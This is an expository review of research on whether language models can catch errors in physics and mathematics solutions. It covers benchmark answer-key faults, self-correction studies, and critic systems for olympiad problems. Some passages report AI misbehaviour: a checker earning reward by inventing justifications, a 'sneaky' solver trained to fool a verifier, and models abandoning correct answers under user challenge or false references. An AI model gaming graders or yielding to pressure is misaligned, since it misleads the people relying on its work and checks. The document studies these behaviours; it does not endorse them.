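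Older benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) make models look much worse, largely because of faults in the benchmarks. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a team based mainly at Yale, examined the answers that automatic grading had rejected on four physics benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, had attempted 502 questions, and the graders had rejected its answers to 250. Physicists went through those 250 and attributed them as follows:

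| Source of the apparent error | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference solution | 143 | 57% |
| Grader rejected a correct answer | 95 | 38% |
| Genuine error by the model | 12 | 5% |

The count of twelve errors in 502 questions understates how often the model was wrong. On two of the benchmarks, the model had up to five attempts, and only questions it failed every time went to the reviewers. If a question or its reference answer was faulty, the reviewers blamed the benchmark whether or not the model had also made a mistake. They also did not review the 252 accepted answers, so they could not find wrong answers that matched a wrong reference. After the corrections, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt was 79 percent on physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, and 90 to 95 percent on the other three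 benchmarks.

One of the model's remaining failures was a sign error. In three of four attempts at a problem, it took an extra minus sign from a published paper, where the sign is correct because the paper calculates a related but different quantity. This is a different kind of mistake from Qwen's habitual minus sign. Checking the later algebra would not expose it, and a critic that relied on the same paper might well approve it.

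The model also misapplied conservation of momentum in all four attempts at a problem about a projectile that explodes in midair. The explosion cannot change the fragments' total momentum, so (ignoring air resistance) their center of mass continues along the original path. The model applied this principle to the places where the fragments landed. But fragments can land at different times, and once the first one hits the ground, the ground exerts a force on it and the principle no longer holds. A critic would therefore need to check whether the law's conditions are met as well as check the totals.

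A newer test, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), uses 50 unpublished research-level problems collected from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert up to a day without AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web search and 46 without it, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 in both settings. Each model had only one run per setting, so small differences mean little. No model solved the problem that Astra missed with web search, which asked for an equation that would reproduce a given curve.

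At first, Astra seemed to have made several more errors. When the organizers consulted the specialists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the specialists' solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions in every case.

Weaker models still got problems wrong because of sign errors. GLM-5.3, an open model, solved 21 problems with web search and 26 without it. Chandra and colleagues attribute most of the unexpectedly lower score with search to a set of linked problems in which the model made a sign error early on and carried it through the rest. Catching that error could have prevented several wrong answers.

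Scoring only the final answer also misses errors that do not change it. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained a false step. The researchers had also planned to record the type of each error, but dropped this after a pilot in which annotators chose one of the same two categories about three-quarters of the time.

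### What faulty answer keys do to a critic's score

Most experiments measure the benefit of a critic by comparing answers with reference solutions before and after review. If a reference is wrong, the experiment counts it as a repair when the critic leads the solver from the correct answer to the reference answer, and as damage when the critic leads it from the reference answer to the correct one. Using the same references before and after review doesn't solve this, because the scoring errors cancel only when the critic leaves those answers unchanged.

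Grading errors also distort a critic's measured recall and precision. Suppose a critic had reviewed the 250 rejected answers from the Yale study and flagged only the 12 that were actually wrong. Under the original grading, its recall would have been below 5 percent, while a critic that flagged all 250 would have had a recall of 100 percent.

Graders that reject correct answers can also lead to the false repairs described earlier, in which only the format of an answer changes. On PRISM-Physics, one of the four benchmarks, the grading software rejected 74 of 100 answers. Ansari and colleagues attributed 48 of those rejections to the grader, 26 to faulty questions or references, and none to the model.

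Signs are especially easy to misjudge this way. One problem asked for the force between the ends of a polymer, and the model used a minus sign to show attraction. The reference answer gave only the size of the force, so the grader marked the model wrong. In another problem, the reference answer was −√2 for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative. The correct answer was 2 − √2, and checking whether the ratio could be negative would have exposed the error in the reference.

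A faulty answer key also makes the solver look weaker than it is. Review may therefore appear useful in an experiment even when it would make the solver's answers worse, as with the strong solver in the earlier example.

The problem is more direct when the critic itself sees the reference solution. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models false reference answers and told them that the answers were correct. When the false answer matched a solution's own wrong conclusion, the share of these faulty solutions that the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no reference. When the false answer contradicted a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83 percent of the newly flagged sound solutions, the models blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning.

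*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports the same deference when models grade physics answers. On some multi-step derivations, all five models tested followed a flawed reference even though the working they were grading was clear and consistent. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

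## Experiments on self-review and outside feedback in mathematics and code

Some early studies of self-critique used the answer key during review to tell the model which answers to retry. The gains they reported vanished when other researchers withheld that information.

### Early gains and the answer key

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, comment on it, and rewrite it using the comments. This raised scores by an average of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, including writing dialogue and making code run faster. It barely affected grade-school mathematics, where GPT-4's score rose from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. ChatGPT found nothing wrong with 94 percent of its own solutions to these problems, although about a quarter of them were wrong.

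In *Reflexion*, by Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023), a model that fails a task writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. This raised GPT-4's score on a standard set of programming problems from 80 to 91 percent. But the model needs some signal that an attempt has failed. The experiments got this signal by running tests on the programs and by checking factual answers against the answer key.

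Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-correction with and without an answer key. Models answered a question, reviewed their answer, and then answered again using the review. In one version, the researchers used the key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. In the other, which they call intrinsic self-correction, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

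They used three sets of questions: GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems), CommonSenseQA (1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions from each of the two larger sets. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model and questions | First answer | Review with answer key | One review without key | Two reviews without key |
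|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Even the gains with the answer key don't show much skill at correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so once an answer is marked wrong, four remain, and two random guesses among those will include the right one half the time. Guessing this way would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 to 87.9 percent, close to the 89.7 it reached, and GPT-4's from 82 to 91 percent, well above the 85.5 it reached.

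Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The accuracy of Llama-2, the weakest model they tested, fell from 62 to 36.5 percent on GSM8K after it reviewed its answers twice.

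Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of Self-Refine's successes. The task was to write text using 20 to 30 given words, but only the review instructions made clear that the model had to use all of them. When they repeated the test with GPT-3.5, review raised the share of words used from 53 to 61 percent. With the missing requirement added to the first instruction, the model used 82 percent of the words before review and 75 percent after it. The same thing could happen in physics if the critic is told that upward is positive and the solver is not. Review would then fix some sign errors that could also be prevented by stating the convention in the original problem.

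### Challenges and neutral instructions

Users often ask a model to check its work with a phrase such as "Are you sure?" The FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of such challenges. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, including school science and law. A simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46 percent of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points.

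Accuracy fell by 7 points when the challenge was worded "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by 23 when it was "I don't think so, are you sure?" The drop also varied widely between models, from 1 point for Command-XL, which was often wrong to begin with, to 35 points for Claude 1.3.

All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so their changes were not random. Accuracy still fell because, like the strong solver in the earlier example, they started with more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-4 started with 88 percent right and changed 10 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones.

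Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that the earlier results depended on how researchers had set up the review. Because an instruction to "find problems" suggests that there are some, they wrote neutral instructions that avoided even the words "correct" and "incorrect". They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero.

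Under these conditions, self-review raised the average accuracy of all four models in the main test, but only by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 89 to 81 percent when it was instructed to find problems. One of the six question sets had 361 multiple-choice questions on formal logic and conceptual physics. Each model answered two to five more of these correctly after self-review.

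The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. Both tested the same version of GPT-4 on GSM8K at zero temperature with mildly worded instructions. After self-review, its score fell by half a point in Huang's test and rose by half a point in Liu's. A neutral request for self-review seems to have had little effect on these models.

Liu and colleagues report larger gains for the Qwen 2.5 models. The 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 74 to 85 percent. However, its first answers were unusually weak, less accurate than those of the model half its size. Some of the gain may therefore be false repair caused by unreadable first answers.

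### Finding the mistake and fixing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2024) tested finding and correcting errors separately, on simple tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. The models often failed to find errors but could correct them when told where they were. GPT-4 was the best at finding errors, but succeeded only about half the time.

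*ReFlect* (2026) reports less encouraging results on repairing wrong answers, from tests of 70-billion-parameter models on 300 problems that require long chains of reasoning. When the system reviewed an answer and tried again, it reached the correct one only 5 to 16 percent of the time. Changing the feedback from written criticism to the output of executed code made little difference. The models often could not solve the problem even after learning what was wrong with their attempt.

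Nine checking methods also detected errors poorly, with false-positive rates of 76 to 98 percent, where a false positive is a wrong answer marked as correct. One of the nine is labeled a "ground-truth oracle", which by its name should never pass a wrong answer, so I would not put much weight on the exact range.

Task difficulty probably explains most of the difference. Sorting words is easy once someone points to the misplaced word, but a long problem may need an idea that the model doesn't have. Sign errors are more like the misplaced word. A sign has only two possible values, so a critic that correctly locates a wrong sign has also found the repair, and the solver only needs to redo the steps that follow. But if the critic flags a correct sign, a solver that flips it will always introduce an error.

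### Models trained to reason at length

Since 2024, developers have trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is full of remarks such as "wait" and "let me check", and it looks like the self-critique that earlier models lacked.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what reflection achieves. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, had another model mark every place where a solution reached a possible final answer, and compared each answer with the next. Over 90 percent of the reflections between answers left a right answer right or a wrong answer unchanged. In most cases, fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one.

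That 90 percent makes self-review look worse than it is, because a check should confirm an answer that is already right. The effect on accuracy is a better measure. The text the models wrote after their first answer made up 17 to 48 percent of their output and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. If 80 percent of a model's first answers are right, a gain of 3.5 points is equivalent to fixing about one wrong answer in six.

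Kang and colleagues also asked why training on solutions with many reflections improves a model. They cut off worked solutions at different points, from the first answer to the sixth, and trained two small models on equal amounts of each kind of text. The models that saw six answers per solution scored about 4 points higher than those that saw one. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and better correction contributed only 0.3 points.

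Models also check their work before giving a first answer, and counting only later revisions misses these checks. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 classify the reflective steps in solutions by four reasoning models. Between 85 and 95 percent of the rechecks of earlier results only confirmed them. If the other 5 to 15 percent find a mistake, a solution with dozens of rechecks may still contain several real corrections. Long and colleagues also suppressed rechecks judged unnecessary based on past experience, which shortened the output by up to 20 percent without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

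*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that such checks are useful. The researchers took 1,260 solutions from five models to problems in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and debating. They broke the solutions into small steps and used language models to label how the steps depend on one another. The reasoning models averaged 19 checks in the middle of each solution and 6 checks of a final answer.

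When a model explicitly corrected an earlier statement, a judge model rated 64 percent of the original statements and 84 percent of the replacements as correct. About 20 percent of the replacements supported a correct final answer, compared with 5 percent of the originals. Mid-solution checking therefore improved the work on average, although many of the statements that the models replaced were already valid.

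Lee and colleagues also traced what became of wrong steps in the reasoning models' solutions:

| Fate of the wrong step | Share |
|---|---|
| No later answer depended on it | 79.6% |
| It fed into an answer that was right anyway | 6.0% |
| It led to a wrong final answer | 14.4% |

A critic that flagged every wrong line in a model's rough working would mostly flag lines the model had already abandoned. Giving the critic the final derivation is a much better way to check a physics result.

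The models' comments on their own steps give some indication of which steps are wrong. The judge rated 78 percent of steps correct when the model had commented on them favorably, 66 percent when it had expressed uncertainty, and 46 percent when it had been negative. A reviewer could use expressions of doubt to decide where to start reading, but a model's criticism of a step doesn't reliably show that the step is wrong.

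### Planted errors and natural ones

In many experiments, researchers plant an error in a model's working and check whether the model recovers. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, show why the results can make models look better at catching errors than they are. They inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models. On grade-school problems, the three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family seldom pointed out the mistake and usually carried it through to the end of their thinking. Yet in 55 to 78 percent of cases, the final answer was right even though the thinking had ended in a wrong one.

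To test whether the models were ignoring the corrupted reasoning and solving the problem again, Phan and colleagues hid the question, leaving only the reasoning. The silent recoveries still occurred. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, more often corrected the error openly, in 43 percent of the grade-school problems and 82 percent of a harder set.

The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. They followed wrong thinking with a right answer on at most 1.9 percent of all questions, partly because they seldom went wrong. A fairer measure counts only the questions where they did go wrong, and they recovered on at most 11 percent of those.

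A model that can add 3 and 4 has the knowledge to reject a wrong sum planted in a solution. But its own error may come from a false belief, such as a misremembered sign convention, which it will apply again when it checks its work. Tests that flip signs in correct derivations therefore probably make models look better at catching their own sign errors than they are.

### Whose mistake it appears to be

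Another question is whether models overlook errors because the errors are their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by showing models the same wrong answer in two places. In one condition, the error was in the user's message. In the other, it was in the model's own reply, and the model could continue writing from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

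If a model reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time when the user makes the error, but 20 percent of the time when the model appears to have made it, its blind spot is 75 percent.

The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models without reasoning training, and was 41 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial questions to real mistakes in Lightman's set of graded mathematics solutions. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the 14-model average by 89 percent, so the models were often able to correct the errors but did not do so without that cue.

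Tsui attributes this blind spot to training data. Ordinary training examples show polished answers and almost never show a writer changing course, while the examples developers use for reasoning models do so often. Training one small model on 5,306 of these reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76 percent. Reasoning models already had almost no blind spot.

Tsui acknowledges that the test cannot separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears, because a model starts a new reply after reading an error in a user's message but must interrupt itself to correct one in its own text. The effect was also much smaller for errors that models had actually made. When Tsui presented these errors as a user's, the models caught only 4 to 11 percent of them.

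Other studies find some favoritism when a model grades its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated identical code as more correct when it appeared to be their own. The effect was concentrated in incorrect code, and letting models reason more did not remove it. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, models also accepted their own answers more readily than those of other models, and this preference was stronger for wrong answers.

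The bias seems to depend on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) describes a test of whether models resist a fix to a draft they wrote themselves when software has confirmed that the fix is correct. The four models tested showed little or no such resistance. This suggests that a solver will accept a correction to its algebra if it comes with solid evidence, even if the solver would not have looked for the error.

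A user can avoid much of this problem by pasting a derivation into a new conversation and presenting it as someone else's work. This takes little effort, but the figures for natural errors suggest that the benefit will be modest.

### Training a model to check itself

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach a model to critique its own work. DeepSeek had a model that could write mathematical proofs and improve them when an outside checker pointed out flaws. When the model judged its own proof, however, it tended to call the proof correct even if the checker easily found mistakes.

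The team first trained the checker. Mathematicians graded proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors, and 0 for fatal flaws. The checker listed the problems it found in each proof and then gave a grade. The closer its grade was to the mathematician's, the higher its reward.

The checker could still earn full marks on a bad proof by giving the right grade and inventing the reasons. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second checker to judge whether the listed problems existed and justified the grade. Adding this judgment to the first checker's reward raised the average quality of its reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second checker, while its grades stayed equally accurate. The second checker directly addresses false alarms, which most work on self-critique ignores.

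Finally, the team trained the solver to write a proof followed by a review of that proof. For output in the required format, the reward was

0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned grade) × (quality of the review)

The accuracy term is 1 minus the gap between the solver's grade for its own proof and the checker's grade. If a proof has a fatal flaw, the checker's grade is 0, and the solver earns 0.24 for admitting the flaw in a sound review and 0 for claiming the proof is perfect. If the proof has a minor error, the solver earns 0.62 for admitting it in a sound review and at most 0.50 for claiming the proof is perfect. Only a correct proof with an accurate review earns the full 1, so the solver does best by finding and fixing its errors before it submits.

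The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. To get these results, the model started with 64 proofs for each problem, reviewed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 reviews, and on the others it could usually identify what was wrong with its proofs.

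These scores are for the whole system, so they don't separate the effect of self-review from that of trying many proofs. A separate test on problems from the Olympiad's 2024 shortlist is more informative. The model wrote 32 proofs per problem and graded them itself, and the trained checker rated the proofs it ranked highest considerably better than average. That checker came from the same project, though, and may have missed the same errors as the solver.

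*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) supports the idea that models need specific training in checking solutions. Small models trained on verification became much better at judging both their own solutions and those of other models. Training only on solving problems barely improved their judgment and sometimes made it worse.

DeepSeek's grading scale does not record what kind of error a proof contains. A proof with a wrong sign could score 0.5 or 0, depending on how much of the argument the error invalidates. Physics derivations would also need a different standard, since they often depend on approximations that mathematicians would not accept in a complete proof.

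### The studies that Lu and co-authors cite

In their position paper on physics, Lu and co-authors cite five studies, by Lightman, Wang, Saunders, McAleese and Kirchner, to support the general claim about reflection. Four come from OpenAI. All five concern checking in a broad sense, but they test quite different things.

**Voting.** Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model solve the same problem many times and kept the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. No model reviews the answers, so the method hardly counts as reflection. They tested it on arithmetic and commonsense questions, including some school science, but did not count sign errors.

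Majority voting can remove accidental sign errors. If each of nine attempts has an independent 20 percent chance of the same slip, a majority will contain it only about 2 percent of the time. But if the model misreads a sign convention in 60 percent of its attempts, the vote will be wrong about 73 percent of the time, more often than a single attempt.

Voting remains the baseline that more elaborate methods must beat. Huang and colleagues compared it with a debate in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticized one another's answers to GSM8K problems. With nine responses each, voting reached 88.2 percent accuracy and debate reached 83.0 percent. Much of the apparent benefit of criticism can therefore come from having several attempts.

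*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained a checker on about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in mathematics solutions. The checker estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. A ten-step solution with 99 percent for every step scores 0.90, but if one of those steps gets 20 percent instead, the score falls to 0.18.

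For each of 500 competition-style problems, a solver generated 1,860 solutions and the checker picked the one with the highest score. Its choice was correct for 78.2 percent of the problems, compared with 72.4 percent for a checker trained only on final answers and 69.6 percent for a majority vote.

This study also included 45 questions from recent Advanced Placement physics exams. The step checker picked the right answer to 39, the majority vote to 37 and the other checker to 35. These small differences could be due to chance. The human graders marked steps only as good, bad or neutral, so neither the training data nor the results show how many bad steps were sign errors.

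Later systems have replaced the single number for each step with written criticism. DeepSeek's checker is one example. Another comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dancing with Critiques*, where the model writes five possible next steps, criticizes each one, and chooses which to follow. They tested the method on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It includes 86 on physics, of which two Llama models answered the following numbers correctly:

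| Method | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 24 | 50 |
| Majority vote over five attempts | 27 | 49 |
| Choosing each step without written criticism | 30 | 53 |
| Choosing each step after written criticism | 37 | 56 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the model wrote down its criticism. Writing it down led to seven more correct answers for the small model and three more for the large one. This is encouraging, but the samples are small and the test counts only final answers. A more capable outside critic does not always help. When the larger model supplied the criticism of each step, the smaller model's score on the full set of science questions fell from 38.9 to 32.3 percent.

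Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write critiques of text summaries. People who read these critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people who did not. The study also suggests that models sometimes recognize a bad answer but cannot state what is wrong with it. A model with that limitation might reject a faulty derivation but fail to identify the line containing the error. The main task involved no physics or mathematical derivations.

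A different approach is to have a small outside critic accept or reject a model's answers. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Introspection*, trained a critic with under a billion parameters on another model's right and wrong answers. Across four sets of commonsense and factual questions, GPT-4 scored 86.1 percent without review, 83.4 percent when it criticized itself, and 87.9 percent with the outside critic. The loss from self-criticism agrees with Huang and colleagues' findings. The gain from the outside critic is modest, and Yang and colleagues did not test the critic on calculations.

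In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to criticize code. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one, so the researchers had a record of known errors. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's comments to those of paid human reviewers in 63 percent of comparisons.

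CriticGPT also caught more bugs than the human reviewers, but it invented some. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Of the five studies, this one is closest to the arrangement that Lu and co-authors recommend, in which a person judges a separate critic's objections. Sign errors are fairly common bugs, but the study gives no separate figure for them. DeepSeek's second checker has since automated part of the human role by testing whether each reported flaw is real.

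In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small checker against a larger solver on grade-school mathematics. They trained the solver to write correct solutions that the checker would accept in a "helpful" role, and wrong solutions that the checker would accept in a "sneaky" role. As training went on, the checker became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became easier for people to judge in limited time.

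When the researchers instead trained the solver only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow. According to OpenAI, people checking them under time pressure made nearly twice as many errors as when they checked solutions from the less heavily trained solver. The study did not cover physics or count sign errors, but it is relevant to both, because a reader can verify a sign much more easily if the derivation states its conventions and shows the step where the sign changes.

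Training a model to critique solutions once depended on people or answer keys for the correct verdicts. In the last two rounds of training DeepSeekMath-V2, repeated checks by the model replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues report that these automatic grades agreed well with those of experts. This makes it practical to train critics on far more material, but a proof with an error that every automatic check misses will enter the training data labeled as correct.

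## Critics tested on physics examination problems

Physics olympiad problems give a critic much longer derivations to check than school arithmetic does, and their marking schemes award points for individual steps as well as final answers. Several teams have built systems in which a model solves olympiad problems and a critic, often the same model with different instructions, reviews its work. These systems usually score higher than the model alone, but they also change how the model reads the problem, how it sets out its work and how many attempts it gets, so the critic may account for only part of the improvement.

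### How LOCA reviews a derivation

LOCA (Logical Chain Augmentation) is a system from Peking University that reviews a solution one step at a time. Jian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mastering Olympiad-Level Physics with Artificial Intelligence*, describe the following procedure:

1. The model restates the problem as a list of variables, constraints, starting conditions and quantities to find.
2. It drafts a solution.
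3. It rewrites the draft as a chain of small steps, adding any that it skipped. Each step pairs a principle, which justifies the step, with a derivation, which carries it out.
4. Two reviewers judge every step, one looking at the principle and the other at the derivation. They assume that all earlier steps are correct. A step passes only if both accept it, and the solution passes only if every step does.
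5. If any step fails, the model revises the solution using the reviewers' comments, and a new review begins. The loop stops after a set number of passes in a row or a set total number of failures.

Suppose the solution for the thrown ball contains the wrong formula v = v₀ + gt. The derivation reviewer should reject that step. The reviewers should accept the next step, which gives the height as v₀t + ½gt², because it follows correctly from the wrong formula. The comments then point only to the line that introduces the sign error.

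This method is less suited to finding broken conservation laws. With the wrong formula, the ball's energy grows forever, but no reviewer is assigned to compare the final total energy with the initial total. Jian and colleagues include conservation of momentum among their example principles, so the reviewers do check a conservation law when the solution uses one.

When every step must pass, even a low rate of false alarms can also cause most correct solutions to be rejected, as with the 50-line derivation earlier. If each of the two reviewers independently rejected 1 percent of correct steps, a correct 50-step solution would have only a 5 percent chance of passing three reviews in a row. LOCA's reviewers would need to be considerably more accurate than that for the loop to work as intended.

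### Where LOCA's extra points came from

The theory paper of the 2025 Chinese Physics Olympiad has seven problems worth 320 points in total. The best human contestant scored 204. Jian and colleagues compared LOCA with other methods, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout:

| Method | What it adds to the plain question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Nothing | 282 |
| Self-Refine | The model criticizes and rewrites its own answer | 288 |
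| Debate | Two copies of the model discuss the problem for three rounds | 292 |
| Step-by-step prompting | An instruction to reason in steps | 295 |
| Few-shot prompting | Worked examples | 302 |
| LOCA | Restated problem, rewritten steps and review | 313 |

Worked examples without any review raised the score by 20 points, compared with 31 for LOCA. They also helped more than either Self-Refine or debate. Since LOCA also makes the model set out its reasoning in small steps, some of its gain may come from better reasoning rather than the reviewers' objections. The main paper doesn't separate the two effects. The ablations and a description of the remaining errors are in a supplement.

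LOCA earned full marks on six problems and lost seven points on the other, but on every problem at least one other method did as well or better. Problem 4 accounts for 12 of the 31 points, and the simple instruction to reason in steps also earned full marks there. Taking the best score on each problem from the three methods without review gives 307. Nobody could make that selection without the marking scheme, but it shows that Gemini could already solve nearly all of the exam, so LOCA mainly made it more consistent.

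The 11-point lead over few-shot prompting could also be luck, because each method has only one reported total. In *Physics Supernova*, Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran the same model five times on the theory part of that year's International Physics Olympiad, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points out of 30. The same relative spread on the Chinese exam would be about 12 points. LOCA's advantage over direct prompting is more convincing, since all five models that Jian and colleagues tested scored higher with LOCA. The gain for Doubao Seed 1.6 was 35 points.

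On the IPhO, LOCA raised Gemini's score from 26.4 to 28.6 out of 30. Jian and colleagues replaced the figures with written descriptions to measure derivation rather than graph reading. In Qiu and colleagues' test, which used the original figures, Gemini averaged 21.4. That is five points below its score without LOCA in Jian and colleagues' test, a gap more than twice the size of LOCA's gain. Differences in grading may explain some of the gap, but the figures probably matter a great deal.

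Scores from different papers are a poor way to compare critics. *SciAgent* (2025), which describes another system with a built-in verifier, reports 264 points on the Chinese exam, 18 points below what Jian and colleagues report for Gemini with no critic.

### What the reviewers look for

In Physics Supernova, a managing model chooses when to use several tools, including one that reads figures and one that reviews the solution. Qiu and colleagues removed each tool in turn and ran every version five times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human graders, including former olympiad medalists, graded the answers.

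| Version | Average IPhO score out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 23.5 |
| Without the figure reader | 22.8 |
| Without the reviewer | 22.4 |
| Model alone | 21.4 |

The reviewer added 1.1 points, about half of them on the hardest of the three problems. The standard deviations were 0.8 with the reviewer and 0.6 without it, so the gain is probably more than run-to-run variation, though three problems are a small sample. In Jian and colleagues' test on the Chinese exam, Physics Supernova scored 292, ten points below few-shot prompting.

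The reviewer's instructions mention "incorrect sign conventions", inconsistent units, missing steps and numerical mistakes, but not conservation laws. Such checking is close to the use Lu and co-authors have in mind in their position paper. But Qiu and colleagues report only exam scores, so we don't know how many wrong signs the reviewer found.

However, they tell the reviewer that the solution contains an error, whether or not it does. This is likely to produce false alarms. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a similar instruction to "find problems" lowered GPT-4's accuracy. The managing model then has to identify which objections are wrong.

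PhysicsMinions (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a system from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, divides the review between two verifiers. The first uses a physics checklist covering unit conversions, constants, unsupported assumptions, and formulas applied to the wrong kind of quantity. If the solution passes, a general verifier checks its completeness, logic, algebra and arithmetic. The solver can reject an objection if it explains why, and a solution needs two passes in a row.

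Neither checklist mentions signs or conservation laws. A units check cannot detect a flipped sign, so that error would normally go undetected until the general verifier checked the algebra. In the published example, the physics verifier flagged a characteristic time with the wrong units, and the solver replaced the variable responsible. The general verifier then found a faulty derivation of another quantity. After both repairs, the answer scored 1.1 points, up from 0.2 for the model alone.

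PhysicsMinions raised the scores of the open model Intern-S1 on all seven olympiads in the test. Self-Refine raised them on four, left one unchanged and lowered two. On the IPhO, Yu and colleagues also tried each verifier separately:

| Version with Intern-S1 | IPhO score |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 15.9 |
| System with only the physics verifier | 19.1 |
| System with only the general verifier | 19.3 |
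| System with both | 20.8 |

Unlike the full system, the model alone also doesn't reread figures or improve its draft before any review. A version with those steps but no verifier would show how much the verifiers contribute, but Yu and colleagues don't report one. The clearest comparison is between the last two rows, where adding the physics verifier gained 1.5 points.

Even that gain may be partly due to chance. Yu and colleagues varied the number of consecutive passes from one to five on the same exam. Two passes gave 20.8, and every other setting gave between 18.4 and 18.9. They suggest that more passes cause overthinking. They may instead have chosen the setting that happened to do best, in which case 20.8 is an overestimate. The gains on the other six exams are better evidence that the system as a whole helps. *P1-VL* (2026) later reused the system and added verifiers for chemistry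 and biology.

Yu and colleagues break their scores down by field of physics and type of figure, but not by type of error.

### Textbook problems and smaller reviewers

Olympiads contain few problems, so small differences are hard to interpret. Siddique, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *PhysicsEval*, tested review on 1,962 problems drawn mostly from physics textbooks. Six models first solved each problem and then tried again after one of three kinds of review:

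- **Self-review.** The model checked its own solution and answered again.
- **One reviewer.** Another model, Qwen3-32B, listed possible mistakes for the solver.
- **Three reviewers.** Three smaller models listed mistakes independently, and Qwen3-32B removed objections that it judged false or irrelevant.

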